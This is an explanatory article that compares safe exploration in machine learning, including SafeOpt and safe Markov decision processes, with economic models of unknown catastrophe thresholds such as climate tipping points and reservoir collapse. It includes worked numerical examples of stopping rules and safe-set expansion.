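# Safe exploration in machine learning and economic models of unknown catastrophe thresholds

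## What problem do the two fields share?

Safe exploration is a branch of machine learning that studies how an algorithm can learn about an unfamiliar system without taking actions that would damage it. Environmental economists study a similar problem, in which a planner must decide how high to let some quantity, such as atmospheric pollution, rise when exceeding an unknown level would cause a catastrophe. The two groups use different mathematics, but both study how to approach a boundary that can be located only by approaching it.

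*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) opens with the Greenland ice sheet. At some temperature the ice sheet would start melting dramatically faster, but scientists do not know which. A hypothetical planner chooses each year how much carbon dioxide a society emits. Emissions allow more production and consumption, but they also add to the CO2 already in the air. If the planner stops the build-up early, society gives up benefits it might have enjoyed safely. If the planner lets it continue, any further addition might start the collapse. Economists call the accumulating quantity the stock (Q) and use "threshold" for the level beyond which catastrophe follows.

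*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives a medical example of the problem in machine learning. A clinician must choose stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted over the spinal cord of a patient recovering from an injury. Some patterns help a great deal and others cause pain, and the clinician cannot tell in advance which are which, so trying them at random is unacceptable. But similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so the clinician can start near a pattern known to be safe, record the response, and use it to judge which neighbouring patterns are safe to try next.

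In both cases the decision maker has a safe place to start. The planner has the range of stock levels that society has already lived through, and the clinician has a seed set, the choices known to be safe before exploration begins. The best choice may lie well outside that starting region, so a decision maker who stays there may miss it. Both learn about the boundary by moving towards it. A planner who holds the stock constant learns nothing about higher levels (at least if catastrophes follow at once when the stock passes the threshold), and a clinician who repeats one mild pattern soon stops learning from it. But crossing the boundary does harm that no later decision can repair, so neither can learn where it is by trial and error.

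The two problems match less closely in some respects. Sui and colleagues also tested their method on film recommendations, where a breach of safety means suggesting a film that the user strongly dislikes. The method treats every such breach as unacceptable, though the harm is hardly irreversible. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, define unsafe choices by irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life, yet their survey includes methods that tolerate a fixed number of failures. The available evidence also differs. The clinician gets a graded reading and can see comfort declining before it turns into pain, while the planner observes only whether the catastrophe has happened.

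Both problems can end in incomplete learning, where the learner stops producing informative evidence and so never learns the facts needed to find the best choice. A cautious planner may stop the stock's growth far below the threshold. A cautious clinician may settle for the best pattern within reach of the starting point and never find a better one beyond a painful region.

### Beliefs about a threshold

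The planner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over where the threshold might lie. F(Q) is the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below Q, and f(Q) is the corresponding density, the probability per unit of stock at Q. The planner revises these probabilities as evidence arrives, which is called Bayesian updating. In the simplest threshold models, the evidence is that no catastrophe has happened yet. If the stock has reached 60 units without a catastrophe, the threshold is not below 60, so the planner sets the probability below 60 to zero and scales up the rest so that it again sums to one. The highest stock reached so far, called the record level, then summarises everything the planner has learned.

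Each safe step can make the next one riskier. Suppose the planner initially thinks that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The first unit of increase carries a 1% chance of crossing it. Once the stock has safely reached 60, the threshold must lie in the remaining 40 units, so the next unit carries a 2.5% chance.

The quantity that rose in the example is the hazard rate:

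λ(Q) = f(Q) / (1 − F(Q))

The hazard rate at stock level Q is the chance, per unit of further increase, that the threshold lies just above Q, given that it does not lie below. Liski and Salanié assume that this rate never falls as the stock grows. It can stay constant, as it does under an exponential prior, which sets no upper limit on the threshold.

Because costs and benefits arrive at different dates, the planner also needs discounting, which gives later amounts less weight. At a discount rate ρ, a benefit t years away counts for exp(−ρt) of its size, so at 3% a year a loss fifty years away counts for a little over a fifth of the same loss today. The marginal gain m(Q) is the benefit of raising the stock slightly from Q, ignoring catastrophe. It combines the immediate benefit with the discounted effects of a higher stock from then on. The damage D(Q) is the discounted value of staying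 at Q forever minus the discounted value of what remains after a catastrophe at Q. The planner's stopping rule depends on the sign of m(Q) − λ(Q)D(Q), which compares the gain from one more small step with the chance that the step causes a catastrophe times the loss if it does.

All of this supposes that a catastrophe shows itself immediately. Liski and Salanié drop that assumption, and they compare the situation with a skater on thin ice, who may hear the first crack some time before the ice gives way. Their planner does not hear the crack. With a delay between trigger and event, survival no longer proves that past levels were safe, and the planner has to keep track of the legacy: the probability, given survival so far, that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet appeared. Its formula is

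legacy = 1 − (1 − F(record level)) / p

where p is the probability, judged from the original prior, of getting this far without a visible catastrophe. The fraction is the share of the surviving possibilities in which the stock has never crossed the threshold, and the legacy is the rest. In the example above, with a record level of 60, 1 − F is 0.4. If p is 0.5, because some catastrophes would still be on their way, the legacy is 0.2. Without delays p would also be 0.4 and the legacy would be zero.

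### Learning by trying

Machine-learning researchers start from the bandit problem, in which a player faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. The player wants both to earn money now and to find out which machine is best, and these goals can conflict. Sui and colleagues point out that standard solutions allow some low rewards early on to get better ones later. This is reasonable when only coins are at stake, but unsuitable when a low reward means an injured patient.

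With a few machines the player can try them all. With thousands of stimulation patterns the learner needs some way to generalise from the patterns tried to those not yet tried, and a Gaussian process provides one. It is a probability model over functions that gives each untried point x a predicted value μ(x) and a measure of uncertainty σ(x). Near past measurements the uncertainty is small, and further away it grows. From these the learner forms an interval,

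μ(x) ± √β · σ(x)

which reads as "the best guess, give or take a margin". A larger β widens the margin and makes the learner more cautious. The choice of β depends on the failure allowance δ, the probability of a safety breach that the method permits over the whole run. If δ is 0.05, the guarantee is that with probability at least 95% every choice the learner tries is safe, provided the assumptions about the function hold.

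One of those assumptions is a limit on steepness. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on how fast the function can change as the choice changes, and it allows a measurement at one point to certify its neighbours. Write ℓ(x) for the lower end of the interval at a choice x that is already safe, d(x, x′) for the distance from x to a new choice x′, and h for the lowest acceptable value. The new choice is safe if

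ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The test requires the value at x′ to be acceptable even if the value at x is as low as the evidence allows and falls as steeply as it can on the way to x′. Suppose the comfort score must not drop below 5, a tried setting scores at least 9, and the score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every setting within two units of the tried one is then safe. The choices that pass the test at a given time form the safe set. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, enlarges this set by measuring inside it and applying the test again.

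In a bandit problem, trying one pattern does not change which patterns are available next, but a robot's next options depend on where its last movement took it. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, in which actions move an agent between states and bring rewards, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Most work on exploration in such models assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that few physical systems satisfy this assumption. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

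They ask instead for a high return probability, the probability, under the agent's beliefs, that it can get back to its home state. In simplified notation their condition is

average over beliefs and over Sᴛ of P(home from Sᴛ) ≥ required level

where Sᴛ is the state in which the agent finds itself when someone calls it back. For the helicopter, this means that whenever the operator ends the experiment, the machine can land safely with at least the required probability. Moldovan and Abbeel also use the letter δ for that level, which invites confusion. Their δ is a chance of success and should be close to one, whereas the δ of Sui and colleagues is a chance of failure and should be close to zero.

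### How the two literatures developed

The economic work goes back to two articles from 1976. In one, Murray Kemp asked how fast the owner of a mine or an oil field should use it up without knowing how much is there. Economists now call this the problem of eating a cake of unknown size, and the threshold is the point at which the resource runs out. According to *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar, 2005), Kemp showed that the best rate of extraction need not decline over time, whereas it does decline when the owner knows the size of the stock. The other article, *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976), treats a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces consumption to zero. It separates temporary catastrophes, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, from irreversible ones, such as running out of a resource that has no substitute.

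In a later review, *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, Tsur and Zemel (2012) attribute the uncertainty in Kemp's problem to ignorance, because the size of the cake is fixed but the owner doesn't know it. They attribute the uncertainty in Cropper's to genuine randomness, because a catastrophe also depends on chance conditions such as the weather. If the threshold is fixed and its effects are immediate, a planner who stops increasing the stock faces no further risk, whereas a random event can still occur after the planner stops. Only the first kind of problem has much in common with safe exploration, because surviving at a level shows that it is safe for the future only when the threshold is fixed and its effects are immediate.

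Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel developed that family during the 1990s. Their *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (1994) begins with the Tellico dam in Tennessee, which was nearly complete in 1973 when a zoologist found a previously unknown fish, the snail darter, in the river it was about to flood. In their model, a planner diverts water from a stream whose wildlife needs some unknown minimum level. The danger comes from the level falling, so the hazard rate becomes f/F, but the logic is the same as for rising pollution. The model extends an analysis of groundwater that built on Cropper's work. That analysis, in which pumping may permanently ruin an aquifer, is the subject of *Uncertainty and irreversibility in groundwater resource management* (1995). Tsur and Zemel then applied the approach to greenhouse gases in *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996). They found that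 when the planner does not know the trigger level, there is an interval of pollution levels at which the best policy is to hold the stock where it is. If the planner ignores the risk, the best policy moves the stock toward a single level from any starting point.

Machine learning took up its version of the problem about a decade later, first in an industrial setting. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted an algorithm to learn how to run a gas turbine at high output, where the combustion chamber can develop a "humming" that damages the machine. The humming may keep growing after the controller starts to cut the fuel, so many states with acceptable current rewards lead inevitably to damage. Hans and colleagues called these states supercritical. Their method estimates how bad things could get after each action, keeps a backup policy for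 returning to familiar states, and gradually expands the explored area from a safe start. In a simplified simulation, it gathered enough data to find a policy as good as the optimal one without ever causing damage. The closest earlier approach they knew of, apprenticeship learning, relied on a teacher who already acted safely.

Moldovan and Abbeel objected that Hans and colleagues judged safety from the best estimate of how the system behaves and ignored how uncertain that estimate was. Their own definition of safety accounts for this uncertainty, which takes considerable extra computation. Sui and colleagues cite both papers but return to the simpler bandit setting, where a choice does not change the state of the world. Their approach is less general, but they prove that the algorithm eventually finds a near-optimal choice among those it can safely reach. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning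 with Gaussian Processes*, from the same period, presents a method for learning an accurate model of an engine or turbine while keeping measurements away from critical regions.

Both literatures have kept growing, but separately. Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, review efforts to include catastrophic events in large numerical climate models, and Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, cover work on Bayesian learning, strategic behaviour and laboratory experiments with human subjects. Liski and Salanié discuss no work on safe exploration in their account of related research, and Sui and colleagues discuss no threshold economics in theirs. The closest connection between the fields is the bandit problem. Sui and colleagues present their method as a bandit algorithm with a safety requirement, and Liski and Salanié remark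 in a footnote that their planner in effect runs a continuum of bandits, one for each threshold tried. Comparing the two fields therefore requires working from the primary texts of each.

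## How far should a planner go when the threshold is unknown?

Suppose a catastrophe happens as soon as the stock passes the threshold. A planner who has reached a record level Q without a catastrophe can then hold the stock there forever without risk. Whether the planner should go further depends on the value of the next small step.

### The stopping rule

Liski and Salanié measure the value of going higher against the option of holding still. Write u(q, Q) for the benefit per year when the stock is Q and grows by q a year. A planner who holds the stock at Q receives u(0, Q) every year, which at a discount rate ρ is worth u(0, Q)/ρ in total. The marginal gain and the damage are then

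m(Q) = ∂u/∂q + (1/ρ) · ∂u/∂Q, with both derivatives taken at q = 0

D(Q) = u(0, Q)/ρ − V(Q)

where V(Q) is the value of everything that comes after a catastrophe at Q. In the climate case the second term of m(Q), the lasting effect of extra carbon dioxide, is usually negative.

Now let the planner raise the stock by a small amount ε and then stop again. If nothing happens, the planner gains m(Q)ε. Survival has cut off the prior below Q, so the chance that the threshold lies within the next ε units is [F(Q + ε) − F(Q)] / [1 − F(Q)], or about λ(Q)ε. In that event the planner loses D(Q). The expected net gain is therefore

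ε · [m(Q) − λ(Q)D(Q)]

and a small step is worth taking as long as m(Q) exceeds λ(Q)D(Q).

A longer climb is a chain of such steps, and the planner reaches each one only if the earlier ones went well. If the climb is quick enough for discounting along the way not to matter, raising the stock from a record level r to a new level s is worth

∫ from r to s of [m(x) − λ(x)D(x)] · [1 − F(x)] / [1 − F(r)] dx

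where the last fraction is the probability of getting as far as x. Liski and Salanié assume that the marginal gain falls as the stock grows, while the hazard rate and the damage never fall. The difference m − λD can then only shrink. It is positive up to some level, which they call QE0, and negative beyond it, so the climb should end at QE0.

### Why many levels can be resting points

A second level matters for the result. QN is the stock at which the marginal gain itself falls to zero, and it is where the planner would take the stock if catastrophes were impossible. It cannot lie below QE0, because at QE0 the marginal gain still has to cover the risk. For a planner whose current stock is also the record, and for a QE0 within the range where the threshold might lie, Liski and Salanié prove that the best policy depends on the starting point in the following way:

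- If the stock starts below QE0, the planner raises it towards QE0.
- If it starts between QE0 and QN, the planner keeps it where it is forever.
- If it starts above QN, the planner lowers it towards QN.

Tsur and Zemel first obtained this result in 1994, under stronger assumptions. The middle case is the same kind of interval they later found for greenhouse gases.

The interval exists because only increases in the stock carry risk. At a stock between QE0 and QN, adding a unit would bring the gain m(Q) but also the larger expected loss λ(Q)D(Q). Removing a unit would give up m(Q), which is still positive, without reducing the risk, because the planner already knows that the present level is safe. In an ordinary problem, the net gain from adding a unit equals the net loss from removing one, so the planner can rest only where both are zero. Here they differ by λ(Q)D(Q), so the planner can rest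 at any stock where the first is at most zero and the second is at least zero.

Two societies with the same preferences and initial beliefs may therefore settle permanently at different stock levels because one was more reckless, or luckier, in the past. A society that has cut its stock below its past peak can also return to that peak safely, since it has been there before.

In Tsur and Zemel's stream model, a species dies out if the water falls below an unknown level. The planner then pays a fixed penalty and goes on using the stream. Tsur and Zemel derive the interval from two simpler problems. In the first, there is no penalty, and the planner takes the stream to a single level, called the free level here. In the second, the planner pays the expected penalty for every fall in the water and receives the same amount back for every rise. This planner also heads for a single level, but a higher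 one.

In the real problem, letting the stream fall carries the same penalty as in the second problem, while letting it rise carries no risk, as in the problem without a penalty. Between the two levels, a planner who faces the penalty would let the stream rise, so letting it fall cannot be best. A planner who faces no penalty would let it fall, so letting it rise cannot be best either. The best choice in the real problem is therefore to keep the stream at its current level.

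Tsur and Zemel also solve the problem for a planner who knows the critical level. This planner compares the penalty with the gain from drawing the stream down past that level. If the penalty is larger, the planner stops exactly at the critical level. If it is smaller, the planner knowingly lets the species die out. A slight change in the penalty can therefore change the final water level a lot. When the planner does not know the critical level, a higher penalty raises the upper end of the interval gradually. If the penalty is high enough, every level above the free level becomes a resting point, and the planner never draws the stream down.

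### A worked example

Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that the marginal gain is always 10, and that a catastrophe always costs 8. The hazard rate under this prior is 1/(1 − Q), so the planner goes on while

10 > 8 / (1 − Q)

which holds until Q reaches 0.2. A planner who starts from zero stops there, having accepted a 20% chance of catastrophe on the way.

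The integral above gives the value of stopping at any other point. Climbing from 0 to s is worth 2s − 5s², which peaks at 0.2 when s is 0.2. This small surplus is the difference between expected gains of 1.8 and an expected loss of 1.6. A planner who continued to 0.4 would be no better off, on average, than one who stayed at 0.

If another planner inherits a record of 0.3, the hazard rate there is about 1.43, so the expected loss per unit of further increase is about 11.4, against a gain of 10. This planner goes no further, but does not retreat to 0.2 either, because the threshold is now known not to lie between 0.2 and 0.3. If the damage from a catastrophe is 10 or more, the expected loss from the first step is at least as large as the gain, so a planner at zero stays there. In general, the planner stops at 1 − D/m, so halving the damage from 8 to 4 moves the stopping point from 0.2 to 0.6.

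The shape of the prior matters as much as the stakes. Under an exponential prior the hazard rate is constant, so if the gain and the damage are constant too, the planner either never starts or never stops. If the damage grows with the stock, the planner can start and later stop. Liski and Salanié analyze such a case, where the stock Q is all the carbon dioxide society has ever emitted. Each unit emitted is worth u₁, an intact climate is worth u₀ a year, and a catastrophe leaves society worse off by v₀ for every unit emitted so far. The damage is therefore u₀/ρ + v₀Q, where ρ is the discount rate. If crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe immediately and the hazard rate is a constant λ, the planner stops when Q reaches (u₁/λ − u₀/ρ)/v₀, provided this is positive.

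The rule can also fail if the hazard rate can fall. Suppose the gain is still 10 and the damage 8, but there is an even chance that the threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise the stock can safely rise to its physical limit of 2. At 0.1 the hazard rate is 5, so the next small step has an expected loss of 40 per unit against a gain of 10, and the planner should stop under the rule. But a planner who continued to 2 would gain about 5.8 on average. Assuming that the hazard rate never falls excludes such cases, but this is an assumption about the planner's beliefs, and the evidence may not support it.

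### One step or several

In the simplest models, it is a waste of time for the planner to approach the threshold in small steps and pause after each one to see what happens. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, explains why with a model of a freshwater reservoir. Rain refills the reservoir every year, but if the users draw too much in any one year, saltwater enters and ruins it permanently. The users know how much they have drawn safely in the past.

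Diekert calls the learning in this model "affirmative". After a year without saltwater, the planner knows that the latest level of use is safe but has learned nothing about how near the limit is. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon. Most people have a fair idea of how large balloons get before they burst, but nobody can tell when a particular one will.

For a single owner with a safe level s, the problem is to choose the size d of the next increase. The value of the reservoir is

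V(s) = max over d of { u(s + d) + β · P(s, d) · V(s + d) }

where u is the benefit from a year's use, β is the weight on the following year, and P(s, d) = [1 − F(s + d)] / [1 − F(s)] is the probability that the increase does no harm. An owner who makes no increase this year learns nothing, and so faces the same choice next year. If an increase is worth making then, it is worth making now.

Splitting the increase doesn't help either, because the survival probabilities multiply. With a threshold equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a single step from 0 to 0.2 succeeds with probability 0.8. A step to 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.9, and if it does, a second step to 0.2 succeeds with probability 0.8/0.9, so the overall probability is again 0.8. The owner runs the same risk but waits longer for the benefit. Diekert proves that the best plan has at most one increase, in the first year,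 and that the owner stays at the new level if the reservoir survives.

He also proves that the best increase is smaller when the safe level is higher, since the owner then has less to gain and more to lose. The effect can be so strong that, if the reservoir survives, an owner who starts from a higher safe level ends up drawing less. Suppose the benefit equals the amount drawn, β is 0.9, and the prior is still uniform. An owner who starts from nothing should step straight to about 0.56, which is worth 2.78. Stopping at 0.3 on the way lowers this to 2.65. But an owner who already knows that 0.3 is safe should go only to about 0.54, and one whose safe level is 0.53 or more should not increase it.

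All this assumes that the size of the overshoot doesn't matter. In Diekert's basic model, a ruined reservoir is worth nothing, whether the owner exceeded the limit by a little or a lot. If a larger overshoot does more harm, small steps limit the harm, and Diekert finds that repeated steps can be best when this effect is strong enough. He cites a 1991 model by Rafael Rob in which firms do not know how large their market is. They expand gradually because building far too much capacity costs a lot, while building too little several times costs little. Limits on speed also spread an increase over time. In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner can raise the stock only so fast each year but has no reason to pause along the way.

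Diekert contrasts affirmative learning with bandit problems, where each trial gives a random sample and repeating a trial at the same setting improves the estimate. In the reservoir, the planner learns nothing new from a second year at the same level.

When several users share the reservoir, each keeps the whole gain from drawing more, while everyone shares the risk. A rush to empty the reservoir is always one equilibrium, meaning that no single user can do better by holding back while the others rush. In another, more cautious equilibrium, the users either stay at the safe level or increase their use once. That increase is usually larger than a single owner would choose, but if the reservoir survives it, staying at the new level is also the best policy for the group.

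### Models without learning

Many economic models of catastrophe leave out the threshold and assume a yearly risk h(Q) that depends only on the current stock. The probability of surviving to time t is then

exp(−∫ from 0 to t of h(Qₛ) ds)

In such a model, the risk at a given stock stays the same however long the planner has survived there. If h is 2% a year at some stock, a planner who holds the stock there has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for fifty years and a 14% chance of avoiding it for a hundred. Diekert objects that in such models the catastrophe eventually happens with certainty, even if everyone stops polluting. He thinks it is more realistic to assume that people can avoid the event by staying at or below a level that has already proved safe.

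Both approaches use a hazard rate, but Liski and Salanié point out that they give the planner different things to control. If the catastrophe is bound to come, the planner can still limit how bad it will be, and so cares about D′(Q), the extra damage from a slightly higher stock when it arrives. If the planner has so far avoided the catastrophe, the main concern is λ(Q)D(Q), the risk of triggering the whole damage. When the damage is large but the same at every stock, D′(Q) is zero, so the first planner has no reason to restrain the stock to limit damage, while the second may have strong reason to stop raising it. Lowering the stock reduces the first planner's yearly risk if h rises with the stock, but it makes the second no safer, because that planner already knows that the record level is safe.

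In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity And Ecological Events*, Tsur and Zemel find that the best policy depends on the type of uncertainty, and that the interval of resting points applies when the threshold is fixed but the planner does not know where it is.

### A simulation of climate policy

The models so far are simple enough to solve by hand, but they do not show how much an unknown threshold would change policy in practice. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown temperature threshold to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the world economy and the climate. Each year, the planner chooses how much to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27°C of warming since 1900, so its expected value in 2005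 was 2.5°C.

In this model, crossing the threshold permanently changes how the climate behaves but does not end the world. In one set of runs, it strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming, so that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. In another set, it weakens the oceans, soils and forests that absorb carbon dioxide, cutting the flow out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75%. Lemoine and Traeger first work out the best policy for the world after a crossing, then use that policy's value to find the best policy before one.

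Without any threshold, the best policy lets warming peak at 3.3°C, in the year 2187. A threshold that would strengthen feedbacks lowers the peak to 3.0°C in the mildest version and 2.8°C in the most severe. One that would weaken carbon absorption lowers it to between 3.2°C and 3.0°C. These figures are for a world that happens never to cross the threshold. The best carbon tax in 2015 rises from about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide to as much as $14. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the published version of the work, also finds that a threshold lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C and that its effect on the tax grows over time.

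The reduction is smaller than the word "catastrophe" might suggest. Under the planner's prior, a path that peaks at 2.8°C has a nearly 60% chance of crossing the threshold, compared with a little under 75% for the path that ignores the threshold. The planner accepts this much risk partly because it can still respond after a crossing, for example by cutting emissions much more deeply. The best peak also depends on the prior. When Lemoine and Traeger lowered the upper limit for the threshold from 4.27°C to 3°C, the best peak under the most severe versions fell to just above 2.5°C. As they raised the limit, the results moved back towards those without a threshold. Ambiguity about the prior made less difference.

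They also tested whether the planner would hold the temperature at the highest level already reached safely, as the simpler theory predicts. In a version where temperature responds at once to carbon dioxide, it stays at that level for most of the following century. This happens because of the one-sided risk described above, where one more unit of emissions would bring a new danger but one unit less would remove none. The temperature eventually falls because cutting emissions becomes cheaper over time in DICE.

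In the full model this plateau disappears. Warming lags behind emissions, so the temperature peaks only when the concentration of carbon dioxide is already falling. To hold the temperature at its peak, the planner would have to let emissions rise again, which is usually not worthwhile. Because of the lag, this year's emissions also have only a small effect on next year's temperature, and most of the increase in the tax comes from their effect on later threshold crossings. The resting interval therefore applies to stocks that the planner can control directly, not to a climate with inertia.

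Learning in this model takes many years, unlike in the reservoir. Diekert gives two reasons: the damage grows the further the temperature overshoots the threshold, and capital builds up gradually, which limits what the planner can do in any one year. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) later extended the model to three thresholds at unknown levels, where crossing one can change the chance of crossing the others.

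### A stock that also moves at random

In all of these theoretical models the planner can hold the stock still. Real fish stocks and water reserves also rise and fall with the weather, and a planner who extracts nothing at all may still see a reserve sink to a level it has never reached before. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, solve a problem of this kind. A decision maker extracts from a reserve that fluctuates at random, and at some unknown low level the reserve tips into a worse state. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

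total discounted extraction before tipping + discounted value of the reserve after tipping

The danger here is that the reserve falls too low, so the record is now the lowest level it has reached. Décamps and colleagues prove that the decision maker needs to track two numbers, the current reserve and this record low. While the reserve is above the record, there is no immediate danger and nothing to learn. When it sinks to a new low, whether through extraction or bad luck, the decision maker risks crossing the tipping point and, if nothing happens, learns that the tipping point is lower still.

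The best policy depends on whether the record low is below a critical level c. If it is, the decision maker lets the reserve grow to a certain height above the record and extracts only what exceeds that height, keeping the difference as a buffer against bad luck. The buffer is smaller than it would be if the decision maker knew that the reserve would tip exactly at the record, because the tipping point may well be much lower.

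If the reserve is at its record low and still above c, the decision maker holds more than is worth keeping and would like to reduce it to c, but the tipping point may lie somewhere on the way. If the decision maker would want to keep no more than c after tipping, overshooting the tipping point does no extra harm, because they would have extracted the same amount anyway. It is then best to extract the whole surplus at once.

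If the decision maker would want to keep more than c after tipping, a sudden extraction might pass the tipping point and leave too little in the damaged reserve. Extracting gradually avoids this, because the decision maker can stop as soon as the reserve tips. But gradual extraction also delays the benefits, so a faster rate can bring the decision maker closer to the upper limit on value. No finite rate reaches that limit, and an instantaneous extraction brings back the risk of overshooting. Décamps and colleagues prove that no optimal policy exists in this case, only policies that come arbitrarily close to the limit by extracting very fast while watching for the reserve to tip.

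## How does safe Bayesian optimization enlarge the set of safe choices?

In the threshold models, the planner learns from a safe step only that the threshold lies further on. In safe Bayesian optimization, the learner measures how far each choice it tries is from being unsafe, and can use these measurements to certify choices it has not tried.

Bayesian optimization finds the best setting of a machine, a treatment or some other system when each trial takes a lot of time or money. The learner keeps a probability model of how the result depends on the setting, uses it to choose the next trial, and updates it with the result. The ordinary version can try any setting, and it often starts far from familiar ones because the model is least certain there. The safe version restricts every trial to the safe set. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a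 review of the field, describes a loop shared by safe methods, which work out which choices are safe, pick the most useful one, and test it.

### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt starts from a finite list D of possible choices, a Gaussian process prior, a Lipschitz constant L, a lowest acceptable value h, and a seed set S₀ containing at least one safe choice. In the original version, a single function f measures both success and safety. The learner looks for the choice with the highest f and must never try one where f is below h.

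Before trial t, the Gaussian process gives each choice x an interval of plausible values, μ(x) ± √β · σ(x). SafeOpt keeps only the values that lie in every interval so far, so the lower end ℓₜ(x) never falls and the upper end uₜ(x) never rises. Each round then has four steps.

1. SafeOpt updates the safe set by applying the Lipschitz test from every choice that was already safe:

   Sₜ = {x′ in D : ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁}

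2. It lists the possible maximizers, the safe choices that could still turn out to be the best. These are the ones whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set:

   Mₜ = {x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) ≥ the largest ℓₜ(x′) for x′ in Sₜ}

3. It lists the possible expanders, the safe choices that would certify something new if their true value lay at the upper end of the interval:

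   Gₜ = {x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside Sₜ}

4. It tries the choice in Mₜ or Gₜ with the widest interval and adds the reading to the model.

Suppose six settings, numbered 0 to 5, lie in a row one unit apart. The lowest acceptable value is 5, L is 2, and SafeOpt has so far certified settings 0 to 3.

| Setting | Lower end | Upper end | Width | Possible maximizer | Possible expander |
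|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | no | no |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | 7 | 9.5 | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 3.5 | yes | yes |

Setting 0 can't be the best, because its value is at most 7 and setting 1 scores at least 8. Setting 3 has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries it next. If the new reading narrows that interval to 7–7.6, setting 4 becomes safe, since 7 − 2 = 5. Setting 3 also stops being a possible maximizer. If the experiment ended here, SafeOpt would recommend setting 1, whose interval has the highest lower end.

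The algorithm can stop once no interval among the possible maximizers and expanders is wider than some chosen accuracy ε.

### How far the safe set can grow

Some safe choices are impossible to certify, however long the learner goes on. To describe the limit, Sui and colleagues define a one-step reachability operator. For a set S of safe choices,

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

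This operator gives the set of choices the learner could certify as safe in one step after learning f to within ε everywhere in S. Its definition uses the true f, so the learner can't compute it, but it is useful for analysis. Applying the operator to the seed set repeatedly until it adds nothing new gives the reachable set. Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best choice in that set, whose value they write as f*_ε. A better choice may exist elsewhere, for example in a safe region cut off from the seed set, but no learner that knows f only to within ε could certify it by this test.

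For example, suppose g measures safety separately from success, and x is safe when g(x) is at least 0. The true function is g(x) = 0.6 − x, so every x from 0 to 0.6 is safe. The learner is given only that 0 is safe and that g changes by at most 2 per unit of x, so L is 2.

Suppose readings have no noise. A trial at 0 gives 0.6. Even if g fell as steeply as possible from there, it would not reach zero before 0.6/2 = 0.3, so everything up to 0.3 is safe. A trial at 0.3 gives 0.3, which certifies another 0.15 and moves the limit to 0.45. A trial at 0.45 gives 0.15 and moves it to 0.525. Each trial covers half of the remaining distance:

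new limit = old limit + (0.6 − old limit) / 2

After ten trials the limit is within 0.0006 of the true boundary, and the learner has never crossed it.

Now suppose the learner can know g only to within 0.05. It has to subtract 0.05 from each value before applying the test, so the limits are 0.275, 0.4125 and about 0.481, and they approach 0.55. Choices between 0.55 and 0.6 are safe, but the learner can never prove it. A coarse list of choices has a similar effect. If x can only take the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a learner with perfect readings stops at 0.5, because from there it can certify choices only up to 0.55, and the next choice is 0.6.

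When readings are noisy, the learner needs repeated trials to get an accurate estimate. If a single reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the learner knows little about the point beforehand, n readings there reduce the uncertainty to about 0.1/√n. A margin of two standard deviations is then 0.05 after 16 readings and 0.025 after 64. Halving the margin at a single point therefore takes about four times as many trials, though readings at neighbouring points reduce the number needed.

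### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues assume that f respects the Lipschitz constant, that the noise is bounded and averages zero, that every choice in the seed set is safe, and that f is not too irregular for the chosen Gaussian process. A number B expresses the last condition, as an upper bound on the complexity of f. Write x̂ₜ for the choice that SafeOpt would recommend at time t. Their Theorem 1 is that, for any ε above 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, both of the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

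- f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t ≥ 1
- f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*

In words, every choice that SafeOpt tries is safe, and from time t* onwards its recommendation is within ε of the best choice in the reachable set. The time t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β · γ) ≥ C · (N + 1) / ε²

Here N is the number of choices the learner could reach with perfect knowledge of f, and C depends only on the noise. γ is the most information that t* readings could give about f, and it grows slowly for the usual smooth models.

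The safety half of the proof shows that the Lipschitz test can't certify an unsafe choice if every interval contains the true value. The allowed failure probability δ therefore covers the chance that some interval ever misses the true value.

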